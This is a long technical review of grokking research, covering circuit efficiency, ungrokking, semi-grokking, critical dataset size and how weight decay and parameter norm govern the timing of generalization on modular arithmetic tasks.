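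Real networks also change less abruptly than the simulation, in which every test answer switches from wrong to right when the generalizing circuit becomes stronger than the memorizing one. Real test accuracy passes through intermediate values because a generalizing circuit is more confident on some pairs than on others.

### Do the circuits give the same logits?

The theorem treats circuits as interchangeable because it assumes they all produce identical logits on the training data. This assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. The trigonometric circuit gives fairly high scores to certain wrong answers, and there is no obvious reason why the memorizing circuit would do the same. If the two circuits give high scores to different wrong answers, a network might benefit from keeping some of both even when κ is above 2.

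It is difficult to measure how far real circuits depart from the assumption. Varma and colleagues, like Nanda and colleagues, attribute to memorization any part of the logits that does not match the trigonometric waves. But both circuits favour the right answers on training pairs, so some of the memorizing circuit's contribution is probably counted in the trigonometric part. They think this is why the measured memorizing logit for the right answer is sometimes strongly negative, even though a circuit that has learned those answers should favour them.

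An older theorem supports a similar conclusion without this assumption. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) take it from Wei and colleagues in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. The margin is the smallest lead that the right answer has over its closest rival on any training example. For networks whose logits scale with a fixed power of the weights, as the penalty on the norm becomes vanishingly small, the weights that minimize the loss approach the largest possible margin for a given norm. Margin for a given norm is close to efficiency, but it applies to the whole network, so the theorem doesn't require dividing the network into circuits.

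Morwani and colleagues used the result to explain why networks represent numbers as waves. They studied modular addition in a network with one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. They proved that if the layer is wide enough, every hidden unit in a maximum-margin solution uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one unit. Other weights without such waves also give the correct answer for every pair of numbers, but with a smaller margin.

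The proof covers training on the full table, so there are no unseen pairs on which memorization and generalization could differ. It also measures norm differently from ordinary weight decay, which may be one reason its solution uses all frequencies while the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used only five. Still, the proof gives a reason, independent of the two-circuit model, to expect a penalty on large weights to favour the trigonometric solution.

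### Do the circuits use separate weights?

In the model, each circuit has its own weights, so the circuits' squared norms add up. Varma called this assumption "completely unrealistic" on AXRP. He said that much of a network's norm comes from the same weights when it memorizes and after it generalizes, with far more overlap than chance would produce. He suspects that both circuits build on whichever weights happened to start out large. When circuits share weights, removing one reduces the total norm by less than the formula implies, because the other still uses the shared weights.

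In at least one setting, the memorizing and generalizing circuits use fairly separate sets of hidden units. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of a modular addition table and gave 35% of the training pairs random labels, which a network can only memorize. Without weight decay, networks fitted almost all the labels and still got nearly every unseen pair right. Their hidden units fell into two groups, one with periodic weights and one without. Deleting non-periodic units lowered accuracy on the random labels but left test accuracy high. When periodic units were deleted instead, test accuracy fell and the network kept its memorized labels.

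With enough weight decay, nearly all the units became periodic. Training accuracy settled near 65%, because the networks now gave the correct sum for the mislabelled pairs. So weight decay removed memorization even though this worsened the fit to the training data. It did this by turning memorizing units into generalizing ones, whereas in the model of Varma and colleagues it only makes fixed circuits stronger or weaker. These networks also used a squared-error loss, so the result does not transfer directly to the cross-entropy argument.

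Another pair of mechanisms overlapped much more. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a transformer that could label an item by using either examples in its input or associations stored in its weights. The second strategy eventually dominated, in a hybrid form that still made some use of the input. The two strategies competed, but they also helped each other develop because they shared some essential parts.

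Circuits also do not keep a constant P during training. In the run Varma and colleagues followed, both the memorizing and the generalizing logits rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the total norm fell. Both circuits had apparently become more efficient, perhaps by losing weights they did not need. A network with spare capacity can also add a second copy of a circuit, which doubles both the circuit's logits and its squared norm. At κ = 1.2, doubling the logits by scaling the circuit up instead multiplies its squared norm by about 3.2.

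Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation needs a gap between memorizing and generalizing circuits. If there were many intermediate circuits, each slightly more general and more efficient than the last, test performance should improve gradually. Modular addition has one modest intermediate step, since a network can memorize a + b and b + a as a single answer, but the network would still be far from learning a rule for the whole table.

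### Does training reach the minimum?

Theorem D.4 locates the minimum of the loss, but whether gradient descent reaches it again depends on κ. When κ is 2 or less, the loss in the model is a convex function of the two circuit weights, so it has no separate local minimum where training could get stuck. When κ is above 2, training can get stuck at pure memorization, because the first small amount of generalizing logit adds a large weight decay penalty relative to its size.

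In the κ = 3 column of the table, moving 0.1 units to the generalizing circuit, starting from nine units of memorization, raises the squared norm from 17.31 to 17.39. The squared norm falls below its starting value only after about half a unit has moved, although a complete transfer would reduce it to 4.3. Above the threshold, the increasing returns that make complete cleanup the best outcome therefore also make it harder to begin.

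Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, found the same division in networks that only multiply matrices together. Their task was to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, and the best solution was the one of lowest rank, built from the fewest independent patterns. In a network with L layers, the smallest squared norm that can represent a pattern of strength s is L·s^(2/L), which has the same form as the expression in Theorem D.4. Training almost surely reaches the overall minimum when there are two layers, but with more layers it can stop at a solution with too many patterns.

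Wang and Jacot also proved that random sampling of training examples eventually moves such a network to solutions of lower rank and, under their conditions, never back to higher rank. They warn that the wait can be "absurdly large". Varma and colleagues train their networks on the whole training set at every step, so this source of noise is absent. Kaarel and Dmitry discuss modular addition experiments in which low learning rates more often left networks memorizing. Dmitry could not tell whether those networks were trapped or just extremely slow.

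Varma and colleagues found direct evidence that training can miss the best solution. They trained networks on small subsets of the addition table, starting either from random weights or from a network that already generalized. In every run, starting from the generalizing network led to a lower final training loss. They also found that networks with different random starting weights settled on circuits of different efficiency. This may be why Chughtai and colleagues' networks often learned one family of matrices when a closely related family would have performed better for the same norm.

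Another mismatch is that the theorem assumes a penalty on the squared norm, while the experiments used AdamW. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if full-batch AdamW converges, it reaches a point that meets the standard conditions for a minimum of the unpenalized loss, with the absolute value of each weight capped at 1/λ. This cap is 1 at the usual grokking setting of λ = 1.

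Under a cap of this kind, circuits would compete only for the weights they share. If the memorizing and generalizing circuits had entirely separate weights, each could grow until its largest weights reached the limit, and nothing would remove the memorizing circuit. Memorization does disappear from these networks, so the overlap that Varma describes may be an important part of the mechanism, or the networks may generalize long before they approach the end point that Xie and Li describe.

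### An earlier version of the argument

The basic idea is older than the theory of circuit efficiency. *Omnigrok* (2022) credits Shah, later one of Varma's co-authors, with suggesting in 2021 that generalizing solutions reach a lower loss than overfitted ones and that this difference guides training towards them. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) came closest to the three ingredients, proposing that grokking occurs when a network first learns patterns that are quick to learn but generalize poorly, while training ultimately favours slower patterns that generalize well.

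In their model, the chance that a pattern classifies a training example correctly follows an S-shaped curve over time:

p(t) = γ / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

Here γ is the highest value the chance can reach, a is the speed of learning and b is the time of fastest growth. The model has a fast heuristic that generalizes, a somewhat slower pattern that overfits, and a slow pattern that generalizes. Real networks trained on modular division learn early that zero divided by anything is zero, and their test accuracy briefly rises above random guessing. Davies and colleagues could turn grokking into double descent, in which test performance improves, worsens and then improves again, by changing only the ceilings γ of the heuristic and the slow pattern.

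They assumed the preference for the slow pattern instead of deriving it. Their formula gives that pattern full control of the test answer whenever it also classifies the training example correctly. Varma and colleagues replaced this assumption with efficiency, which researchers can try to measure and use to predict when the preference should reverse.

Davies and colleagues speculated that weight decay speeds up generalization by hindering memorization, but it can hardly have done so in their own experiments. They typically trained for 400,000 steps with a decay strength of 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.001, which shrinks an unused weight by about 0.4%. Many of their networks still generalized long after fitting the training data, so something other than weight decay must have favoured the general solution there.

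## Do the predictions about dataset size hold?

Varma and colleagues argue that the generalizing circuit is more efficient than memorization only if the training set is large enough. With fewer examples, memorization should need less parameter norm than generalization, so grokking should not happen. They tested this by varying the size of the training set.

### The cost of one more example

Suppose an experimenter adds one example to the training set of a network already trained with weight decay. A generalizing circuit gets the new example right, so it can keep the same weights, logits and norm. But a memorizing circuit almost always gets it wrong, so the loss on that example is high and the circuit needs extra norm to correct it. The norm a memorizing circuit needs for a given logit should therefore rise with the size of the training set.

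Suppose the network stores each example in separate weights with a squared norm of m², and the general rule has a squared norm of g² at the same logit. Storing D examples then takes a squared norm of m²D, which equals that of the rule at D = g²/m². If the rule has the same squared norm as 1,000 stored examples, weight decay favours memorization with 500 examples and the rule with 2,000. Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which the two norms are equal the critical dataset size. They give no formula for it, and this calculation is rough because real memorizing circuits probably share weights between examples. The argument only requires that the norm needed for memorization starts below the rule's and grows with the dataset, while the rule's stays the same. On a very small task, even the full table may contain fewer examples than the critical size.

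The theory also predicts that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay. Decay multiplies the penalties on both circuits' norms by the same factor, so it cannot change which penalty is smaller, just as it does not change the circuits' shares of the logits in Theorem D.4. This assumes that both norms grow with the logits in the same way. Stronger decay makes a network settle at smaller logits, so the critical size would change if one circuit needed relatively less norm at small logits and the other at large ones.

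Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized on addition modulo 53 only with strong weight decay. This seems to conflict with this prediction, but weaker decay may have been too slow to produce generalization before their runs ended.

### Measuring the two norms

To measure how much parameter norm memorization and generalization each require, Varma and colleagues trained networks that should contain only one kind of circuit. For memorization, they gave every training pair a random label, so there was no rule to find, and attributed the whole norm to memorizing. For generalization, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric waves.

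They varied the random seed, the dataset size and the strength of weight decay, which changes the norm at which a network settles. They then sorted the runs into six bands by their logit for the right answer. Within a band, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the generalizing networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size.

These are averages over widely scattered results. Memorizing networks varied much more in norm than generalizing ones, and at the extremes some were more efficient than generalizing networks. Among the generalizing networks, larger norms appeared to go with larger logits only when Varma and colleagues compared runs with the same seed and dataset size. They suspect that different seeds lead to different key frequencies, some of which give larger logits for the same norm. The generalizing networks were also all trained on large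 datasets, so their flat curve is only indirect evidence about the norm needed to implement the rule near the critical dataset size.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, make a similar argument about volume, which they measure by how far they can move a network's weights before its training loss passes a threshold. On image tasks, the solutions found by training on a small dataset had the largest volume on that dataset but generalized poorly. As the dataset grew, their volume shrank faster than that of solutions that generalize better. In modular arithmetic, however, the solutions found with little data had a smaller volume than those found with more data, so volume does not obviously explain why small datasets lead to memorization on this task.

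### Ungrokking

More surprisingly, the theory predicts that a network that has already generalized should return to memorization if training continues on a subset of the data below the critical size. Memorizing such a small subset takes less parameter norm than keeping the general rule, so weight decay should favor memorization. Varma and colleagues call this shift ungrokking.

Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until the networks got every answer right, then continued training them on only part of it. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, or 3% to 12% of the table, with ten seeds for each. On small enough subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Networks trained further on some subsets of intermediate size ended with middling test accuracy. Changing the strength of weight decay barely changed the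 curve of final test accuracy against subset size.

This is probably the strongest evidence for the efficiency account. Networks often forget an old task when they train on new examples, because the new training overwrites the weights the old task needs. Here the subset contains no new examples, and the network already gets every example in it right. The general rule still fits the data, but it now needs more norm than memorizing the subset does.

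Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks, including other modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations. After 100,000 more training steps on a subset of the data, test accuracy had in many cases fallen below 100%, often to nearly zero. The transition point was independent of weight decay for most of these tasks.

In the runs on addition, Varma and colleagues also compared the right-answer logits they attributed to each circuit. As the subset grew, the ratio of the generalizing logit to the memorizing logit rose steadily, by about six orders of magnitude. That is far more than the rough calculation above would suggest, since Theorem D.4 with κ = 1.2, the value in their simulation, would give less than a tenfold change over the same sizes. Real circuits may replace each other much more abruptly than those in the simulation. The measurement may also explain part of the difference,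 because it tends to underestimate the memorizing logit.

Ungrokking is different from the "anti-grokking" reported in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), where networks lost their ability to generalize after about ten million steps on their original dataset. Those networks had no weight decay, so the efficiency theory does not cover them.

### Semi-grokking

Close to the critical dataset size, Theorem D.4 predicts that one circuit takes over completely if κ is 2 or more, and that two evenly matched circuits both remain if κ is lower. In the second case, test accuracy should rise long after training accuracy, as in grokking, but stop well short of 100%. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. Their theory allows either outcome, so failing to find semi-grokking would not have counted against it.

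Varma et al. expected semi-grokking, a delayed rise to only middling test accuracy, to be hard to find. Grokking takes much longer on smaller datasets. The critical size varies between seeds, and test accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the memorizing and generalizing circuits, so only a narrow range of dataset sizes gives middling accuracy. They therefore trained 200 networks, ten seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. These sizes are slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and they hoped some seeds would happen to produce evenly matched circuits.

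At least six runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training. One of them reached a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, before generalizing fully.

In one slow run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The parameter norm then dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a more efficient generalizing circuit, though they cannot explain why test loss rose again at about 32 million epochs.

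The ordinary grokking run they traced generalized well by step 6,000. Its test loss kept falling after step 4,000, even though the generalizing logit was shrinking and the memorizing logit for the right answer was already close to zero. The network was probably still removing the wrong answers that memorization produced on unseen pairs, which fits the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues described.

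Six runs out of 200 is not many, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more training. The runs show that a network can hold a mixture of circuits for millions of epochs, but they are weaker evidence that training would ever settle on a mixture. The networks that ungrokked only partway also support a lasting mixture, because they started with the general rule and lost only part of it.

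Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found semi-grokking on the same addition task. They trained transformers of seven widths on 2,000 to 4,000 examples, with 11 seeds per setting. The widest networks, with a hidden size of 64, needed about 3,000 examples for nearly perfect test accuracy, while those with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000. For each width, accuracy was intermediate across dataset sizes spanning about 1,000 examples. These figures are averages over seeds, so some intermediate values may combine runs that generalized with runs that did not, although they also show a single run that stopped partway. They use "ungrokking" to describe networks that train from scratch on too little data and never generalize, so their experiments do not replicate the retraining result.

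### Several thresholds for one task

The dataset size that gives middling test accuracy differs greatly depending on where training starts. One network that Varma and colleagues trained from random weights reached about 70% with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had first generalized on the full table fell to about the same accuracy when they were then trained on only 800 to 1,000 examples.

The critical dataset size depends on which pair of circuits is competing, so a task has a range of critical sizes and the starting weights can matter. In the rough calculation, the crossing point g²/m² depends on the squared norm of the particular general circuit that the network has found. If training from random weights on limited data finds a circuit with twice the squared norm, the threshold doubles. A network trained on the full table has probably found a more efficient circuit already, and can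 keep it with fewer examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an "oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits compete.

A threshold can also appear because training was too short. *When Data Falls Short* reports that networks did not grok with 25% of the table or less, and describes this as the point below which generalization becomes impossible, but its longest runs lasted 30,000 epochs. Varma and colleagues' network with 1,532 examples, only 12% of its table, generalized after 18 million epochs, 600 times as long. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), none of the 16 networks in a configuration called "frac25" grokked before training ended, but they too might have done so with more training.

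*When Data Falls Short* also got a network to generalize with less data than its reported threshold by changing the training signal. A network learning addition modulo 107 generalized from 20% of the table when it was trained on the answer probabilities of another network, which had already grokked addition modulo 113. These probabilities give more information per example than a single right answer, so the number of examples alone does not determine whether the network can find the rule.

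A dataset-size threshold measured within a limited number of training steps can depend on weight decay even if the critical size does not. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* used at least 30% of the table in every run. Fewer than 60% of its runs with a decay strength of 0.1 generalized within 150,000 steps, while nearly all runs at 1 or above did. The paper conjectures that under weak decay, memorization remains stable however long training continues. Distinguishing this from slow grokking would require much longer runs.

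In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) found a similar dependence in an 11,856-parameter transformer. As weight decay increased, the share of runs that generalized rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero. The amount of data required also depended on the task. With 2,000 examples of ab + cd, all ten networks generalized modulo 8, but only four did modulo 10. With 3,000 examples, all ten generalized on both tasks. Ootani also found that changing the number of processor threads, which only alters rounding errors, reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds without detectably changing the overall success rate. A threshold based on one run at each dataset size would therefore be unreliable.

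Grokking can also disappear when there is a lot of data, because the network no longer memorizes first. Song and Ye (2026, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) trained transformers on half of each modular division table and measured how long similar networks took to fit the same number of random labels. Small networks that fitted random labels more slowly than they learned division generalized without a delay, even when they had the capacity to memorize the training set. Song and Ye extrapolated from their measurements and predicted that no network size would grok consistently at moduli above about 168. At 197 and 199, they found no size at which all ten seeds showed a delay. The general rule may still be more efficient in such networks, but the third ingredient of the theory is missing because the rule is no longer slower to learn than memorization.

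### When some of the labels are wrong

In ordinary grokking, the general rule fits the training data as well as the memorizing circuit does, so the strength of weight decay should not affect which circuit remains. In Doshi and colleagues' experiments with randomly corrupted labels, removing the memorizing circuit reduces the norm but raises the training loss. The strength of decay should matter there, because stronger decay lets the same reduction in norm offset a larger increase in loss.

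Doshi and colleagues found this dependence. At a decay strength of 5, the network still memorized some of the random labels but gave the true sum for others. At 15, it gave the true sum for nearly all of them. At 20, the network generalized, but its weights then kept shrinking until its answers were no better than guesses. They observed this last effect only with adaptive optimizers and certain activation functions, such as the squaring units used here.

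With regularization, the network first reached high accuracy on both its training labels and the unseen pairs, and stopped fitting the random labels only later. The network could therefore generalize before it removed its memorization.

Stronger weight decay also let these networks generalize from less data, which seems to contradict the prediction that the critical dataset size does not depend on decay. But the main runs used a squared-error loss and lasted only 2,000 steps, so stronger decay may just have helped more networks generalize before the runs ended.

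Memorization can also stop affecting a network's answers while the memorizing circuit remains. Batch normalization, which rescales the activity of hidden units, left the memorizing units in place but reduced their influence on the output. In one-layer transformers, it only allowed memorization and generalization to coexist. Doshi and colleagues found that weight decay was essential for removing the random labels completely.

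Removing memorized labels is useful if the labels are errors, but some exceptions are worth keeping, such as irregular verbs or the names of capital cities. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this case mathematically. A rule produces most of the training labels, the rest are random "facts", and the model is scored on both. For kernel regression, a simpler method than training a deep network, the paper shows that a penalty on the weights can help the model learn the rule but make it forget facts. In the paper's experiments on images, deeper networks that learned their own features largely avoided this trade-off.

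## How does the parameter norm set the time of generalization?

Circuit efficiency explains which solution weight decay favours, but not how long a network takes to reach it. An older explanation attributes the delay to the parameter norm, which weight decay shrinks at a known rate. On this account, the network should generalize once the norm has fallen to a suitable value.

### A good range of norms

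In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained a network at many fixed weight norms, rescaling its weights after every step so that only their direction could change. They recorded the training and test loss reached at each norm. The training loss curve is L-shaped, high when the norm is too small for the network to fit the data and close to zero at every larger norm. The test loss curve is U-shaped and lowest in a middle range that they call the "Goldilocks zone".

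A network that starts with a large norm soon fits the training data, but it does so at a norm where the test loss is high. The training loss is almost flat there, so little besides weight decay moves the network. If w₀ is the starting norm, w_c the norm at the bottom of the U and γ the rate of decay, then

w(t) ≈ w₀ exp(−γt), which reaches w_c at t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the time to generalize. The three researchers checked this on a small regression task. A "teacher" network with random weights produced 100 training examples, and a "student" network of the same shape, with two hidden layers of 100 units, learned from them. The researchers doubled the student's initial weights before training. Between decay strengths of 0.03 and 1, the time to fit the training data stayed the same, while the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the decay strength.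 When the student's initial weights were instead half their usual size, it generalized quickly at every decay strength, including zero.

Modular addition doesn't need such a large initialization to show grokking, because memorization pushes the norm far above its initial value. When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark held the norm at a small value throughout training, the delay almost disappeared, which was early evidence that changing the norm changes the timing. But their curves describe only the weights that training finds at each norm, and two networks with the same norm can generalize very differently. The account also doesn't explain why shrinking the weights would turn them toward a direction that generalizes better.

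### Sliding along the solutions that fit

A large network can fit its training data with many settings of its weights, and these settings form continuous curves or surfaces. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that training with very weak weight decay λ has two phases. At first the weights move almost as they would without decay, until the training loss stops falling and they reach such a surface. Then, after a time of order 1/λ, they drift along the surface in the direction that lowers their norm fastest.

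In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) reached a similar result at about the same time. Close to a surface of zero-loss solutions, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to the surface. It corrects any step that would spoil the fit but does not resist movement along the surface, so weight decay controls that movement.

Musat illustrates this with a two-weight model. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains with a squared-error loss on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that sum to 2 fit this example perfectly. The weights start at (−1, 1). Because both inputs equal 1, the gradient changes both weights equally and quickly takes them to about (0, 2).

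The difference between the weights, d = w₂ − w₁, is still 2 at this point, and the training example never affects it. Only decay does. With a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²), the difference shrinks as

d(t) = 2 exp(−2λt)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The weights slide from (0, 2) to about (1, 1), their squared norm falls from 4 to 2, and the model can now add any two numbers. If the test inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the mean squared test error during the slide is about d²/2. It falls from 2 to almost zero while the training loss hardly moves. In Musat's runs, the training loss was very low after about ten steps and the test loss took a few hundred.

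The same example shows that the theory leaves open whether a smaller norm improves generalization. The weights (0, 2) compute the rule "double the second number", which also turns the inputs 1 and 1 into 2. If that were the true rule, the model would be right after ten steps and weight decay would then make it wrong. Boursier and colleagues likewise say that their theorem does not by itself imply any improvement in test loss. Reducing the norm produces grokking only if the general rule needs a smaller norm than the solution the network found first, as Varma and colleagues claim is the case for circuits.

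Neither theory quite covers the usual grokking experiment. Musat assumes a squared-error loss and a decay strength close to zero. The theorem of Boursier and colleagues requires the weights to stay bounded without decay, which rules out cross-entropy training on data that the network can classify perfectly. Musat tested the prediction on modular addition, using a few small two-layer networks with a squared-error loss. The networks' updates followed the predicted direction most closely while test performance was improving.

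### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the same picture into a formula:

T_grok − T_mem ≈ (1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post)

T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which training and test accuracy first pass 99%. V_mem and V_post are the squared parameter norms at memorization and after generalization, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks per step. The formula uses γ = ηλ for plain gradient descent and allows a larger γ for AdamW. It holds only up to a constant factor, and using it requires measuring both norms first.

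They tested the formula on a one-layer transformer with a width of 128 and 512 hidden units in its main block. They trained it on half of the addition table modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001, using ten seeds at each decay strength λ. The last column gives the delay multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm of the norm ratio. If the formula were exact, this adjusted delay would be constant.

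| λ | Runs that generalized | Mean step of generalization | V_mem | V_post, or V at the end | Adjusted delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 447 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 434 |
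| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 | – |

Raising the weight decay λ from 0.1 to 1 brings generalization forward roughly as expected. According to the formula, the delay should shrink by a factor of about 8.5, but the reported values imply a factor of about 12, so the adjusted delay still falls by about 30%.

The two weakest settings are a poor test, because Truong and colleagues stopped those runs at 15,000 steps. At λ = 0.01 an unused weight decays with a time constant of 100,000 steps, so decay alone could have reduced the squared norm by only about a quarter. They conclude that these networks had no norm gap to drive generalization, but they compared the norm at memorization with the final norm of networks that had not generalized. That comparison doesn't show how small the norm of a generalizing solution would have been.

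The best support comes from a comparison of seven moduli between 53 and 127, with seven seeds each. The average delay fell from 2,086 steps at the smallest modulus to 585 at the largest, and the logarithm of the norm ratio fell with it. Measured and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.91 across the 49 runs.

Other comparisons fit the formula less well. For multiplication modulo 97, the delay averaged 3,320 steps over five seeds, about 3.5 times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger norm of the memorized multiplication table. But the formula uses the logarithm of the norm ratio, which was only about 1.2 times as large. Changing the learning rate produces a bigger discrepancy. Reducing it from 0.002 to 0.0001 should lengthen the delay twentyfold if the norms stay the same. Instead, the mean step of generalization rose from 840 to about 100,000, a factor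 of about 120, and one of the five slowest runs did not generalize.

The measured rate of shrinkage may explain part of the problem. At ηλ = 0.001, the squared norm approached its final value at a rate of about 0.0014 per step, 40% faster than ηλ, and the paper attributes the difference to AdamW. But pure decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ per step, so it would shrink the squared norm at a rate of about 2ηλ, or 0.002. The squared norm therefore fell more slowly than it would under decay alone, presumably because the training gradient keeps rebuilding some of the weights. In that case, the delay depends on what the network is learning as well as on the decay rate.

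Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, report runs that suggest the same conclusion. They trained two four-layer networks, 512 units wide, on modular addition with the same learning rate and weight decay. One used ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, and the other used GELU units, a smoothed version. Both generalized at almost the same average weight size, but the ReLU network took 180,000 steps after memorization and the GELU network took 54,000. Weight decay shrank unused weights equally fast in both, so the difference must come from the training gradient. However, this compares only one run of each network, and the time to generalize varied a lot between seeds for ReLU networks.

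### Too little and too much decay

In the delay-law sweep, grokking became unreliable again at λ = 2 and vanished at λ = 5. A network needs some minimum norm to produce logits large enough to fit its training data, and very strong decay keeps it below that norm. Plain gradient descent has the same problem at weaker decay. Ten runs using the settings that worked for AdamW at λ = 1 never memorized the training pairs, and their weights shrank almost to zero. AdamW keeps its steps large even when gradients are small, so it can build up weights against much stronger decay.

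The upper limit on decay strength varies widely between set-ups. Manir and Rupa trained networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 97 for up to 400,000 steps, with three seeds at each decay strength. Their four-layer network, trained using gradient descent with momentum, generalized fastest at λ = 0.001, after an average delay of about 25,000 steps. At twice that strength, none of the three runs fit the training data within 60,000 steps. With weaker decay, one of three runs generalized at λ = 0.00005 and none did at 0.00001.

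Manir and Rupa's one-layer transformer, also 512 units wide and trained with AdamW, was much more tolerant. It failed to generalize at λ = 0.01 but generalized in all three runs at every strength from 0.1 to 5. That range includes the strength at which none of Truong and colleagues' smaller transformers generalized. Manir and Rupa name λ = 5 as the best setting for their transformer, but this seems premature, since with five seeds the mean delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5.

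Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, examined the lower limit more closely. The main model was a four-layer transformer with 820,000 parameters, trained on half of the table modulo 97. Based on 210 runs of fixed length, Verma puts the boundary between memorization and generalization at about λ = 0.016, though longer runs would probably lower it. At λ = 0.1 nearly all runs generalized, and the time to generalize fell from 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 to 83 at λ = 2. At λ = 10 the networks collapsed, and all their attention heads produced the same pattern.

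These sweeps do not fit the simple rule that the time to generalize is proportional to 1/λ. Verma finds that it falls as λ^−0.76. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports λ^−0.64, from networks with two hidden layers and between 100,000 and 960,000 parameters, with one seed for each of 384 configurations. Part of the difference may arise because both papers fit the total time to generalization, which includes the time to memorize, and stronger decay does not shorten memorization. In the delay-law sweep, the total time also falls as about λ^−0.78 between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, while the delay after memorization falls slightly faster than 1/λ. Fits that leave out unsuccessful runs will also understate the average time at weak decay, where the slowest runs never finish.

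The same 384-configuration study gives some reason to doubt that the starting norm matters much. In 14 runs with a clear delay, the norm at generalization was typically 42% of the norm at memorization. The norm at memorization did not predict when a network would generalize, but how fast it fell afterwards did.

### Holding the norm in place

All these results compare networks whose norms were free to change, so a falling norm might accompany generalization without causing it. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) intervened on the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the delay law, so the experiment is not an independent check of it, but it can still either support or contradict the law.

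They first let networks train freely on addition modulo 59, using two layers, 128-dimensional embeddings, 256 hidden units and 12 to 16 seeds per condition. At λ = 1, the norm at generalization (defined as 90% test accuracy) stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the table. At λ = 3, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the time to generalization sevenfold, but the norm at generalization stayed at about 49. On this evidence alone, the network seems to generalize when its norm crosses a critical value.

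They then kept the norm from crossing a critical value during training. Once a network had memorized its training pairs, they rescaled all its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6, the value for runs without rescaling. If generalization required the norm to fall to a critical value, networks held 15% or 30% above 54.6 should never have generalized. They did generalize, and the table gives the median step at which this happened, over 16 seeds per setting.

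| Held norm | Multiple of the free value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalized at every norm they were held at, and the norm affected only how long this took. The wait grew exponentially as the norm increased from 0.85 to 1.25 times its free value, roughly doubling with each increase of 10 percentage points. Above that range, the wait kept growing, but at less than the exponential rate. Truong and colleagues found nearly the same exponent for four moduli between 41 and 71, with 12 seeds per setting. At modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 times the free norm memorized their training pairs but did not generalize within the run, which suggests that the general solution requires a minimum norm.

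At a learning rate of 0.001, no network whose norm was held at 1.30 generalized before step 20,000. Truong and colleagues had earlier stopped their runs at 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, but longer runs showed that a high norm only delays it. The weakly decayed networks that they stopped at 15,000 steps in the other paper might also have generalized with more training.

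The rescaling procedure does not seem to cause the delay, because networks whose norm was held at exactly the free value took about as long to generalize as free networks. Larger weights also make each training step smaller relative to the weights, but this cannot explain the delay either. Going from the lowest to the highest norm reduces the relative step by only about a third. An eightfold change in the learning rate changed the time to generalize by a factor of two to three in most settings, while the change in norm changed it by a factor of 19 or more.

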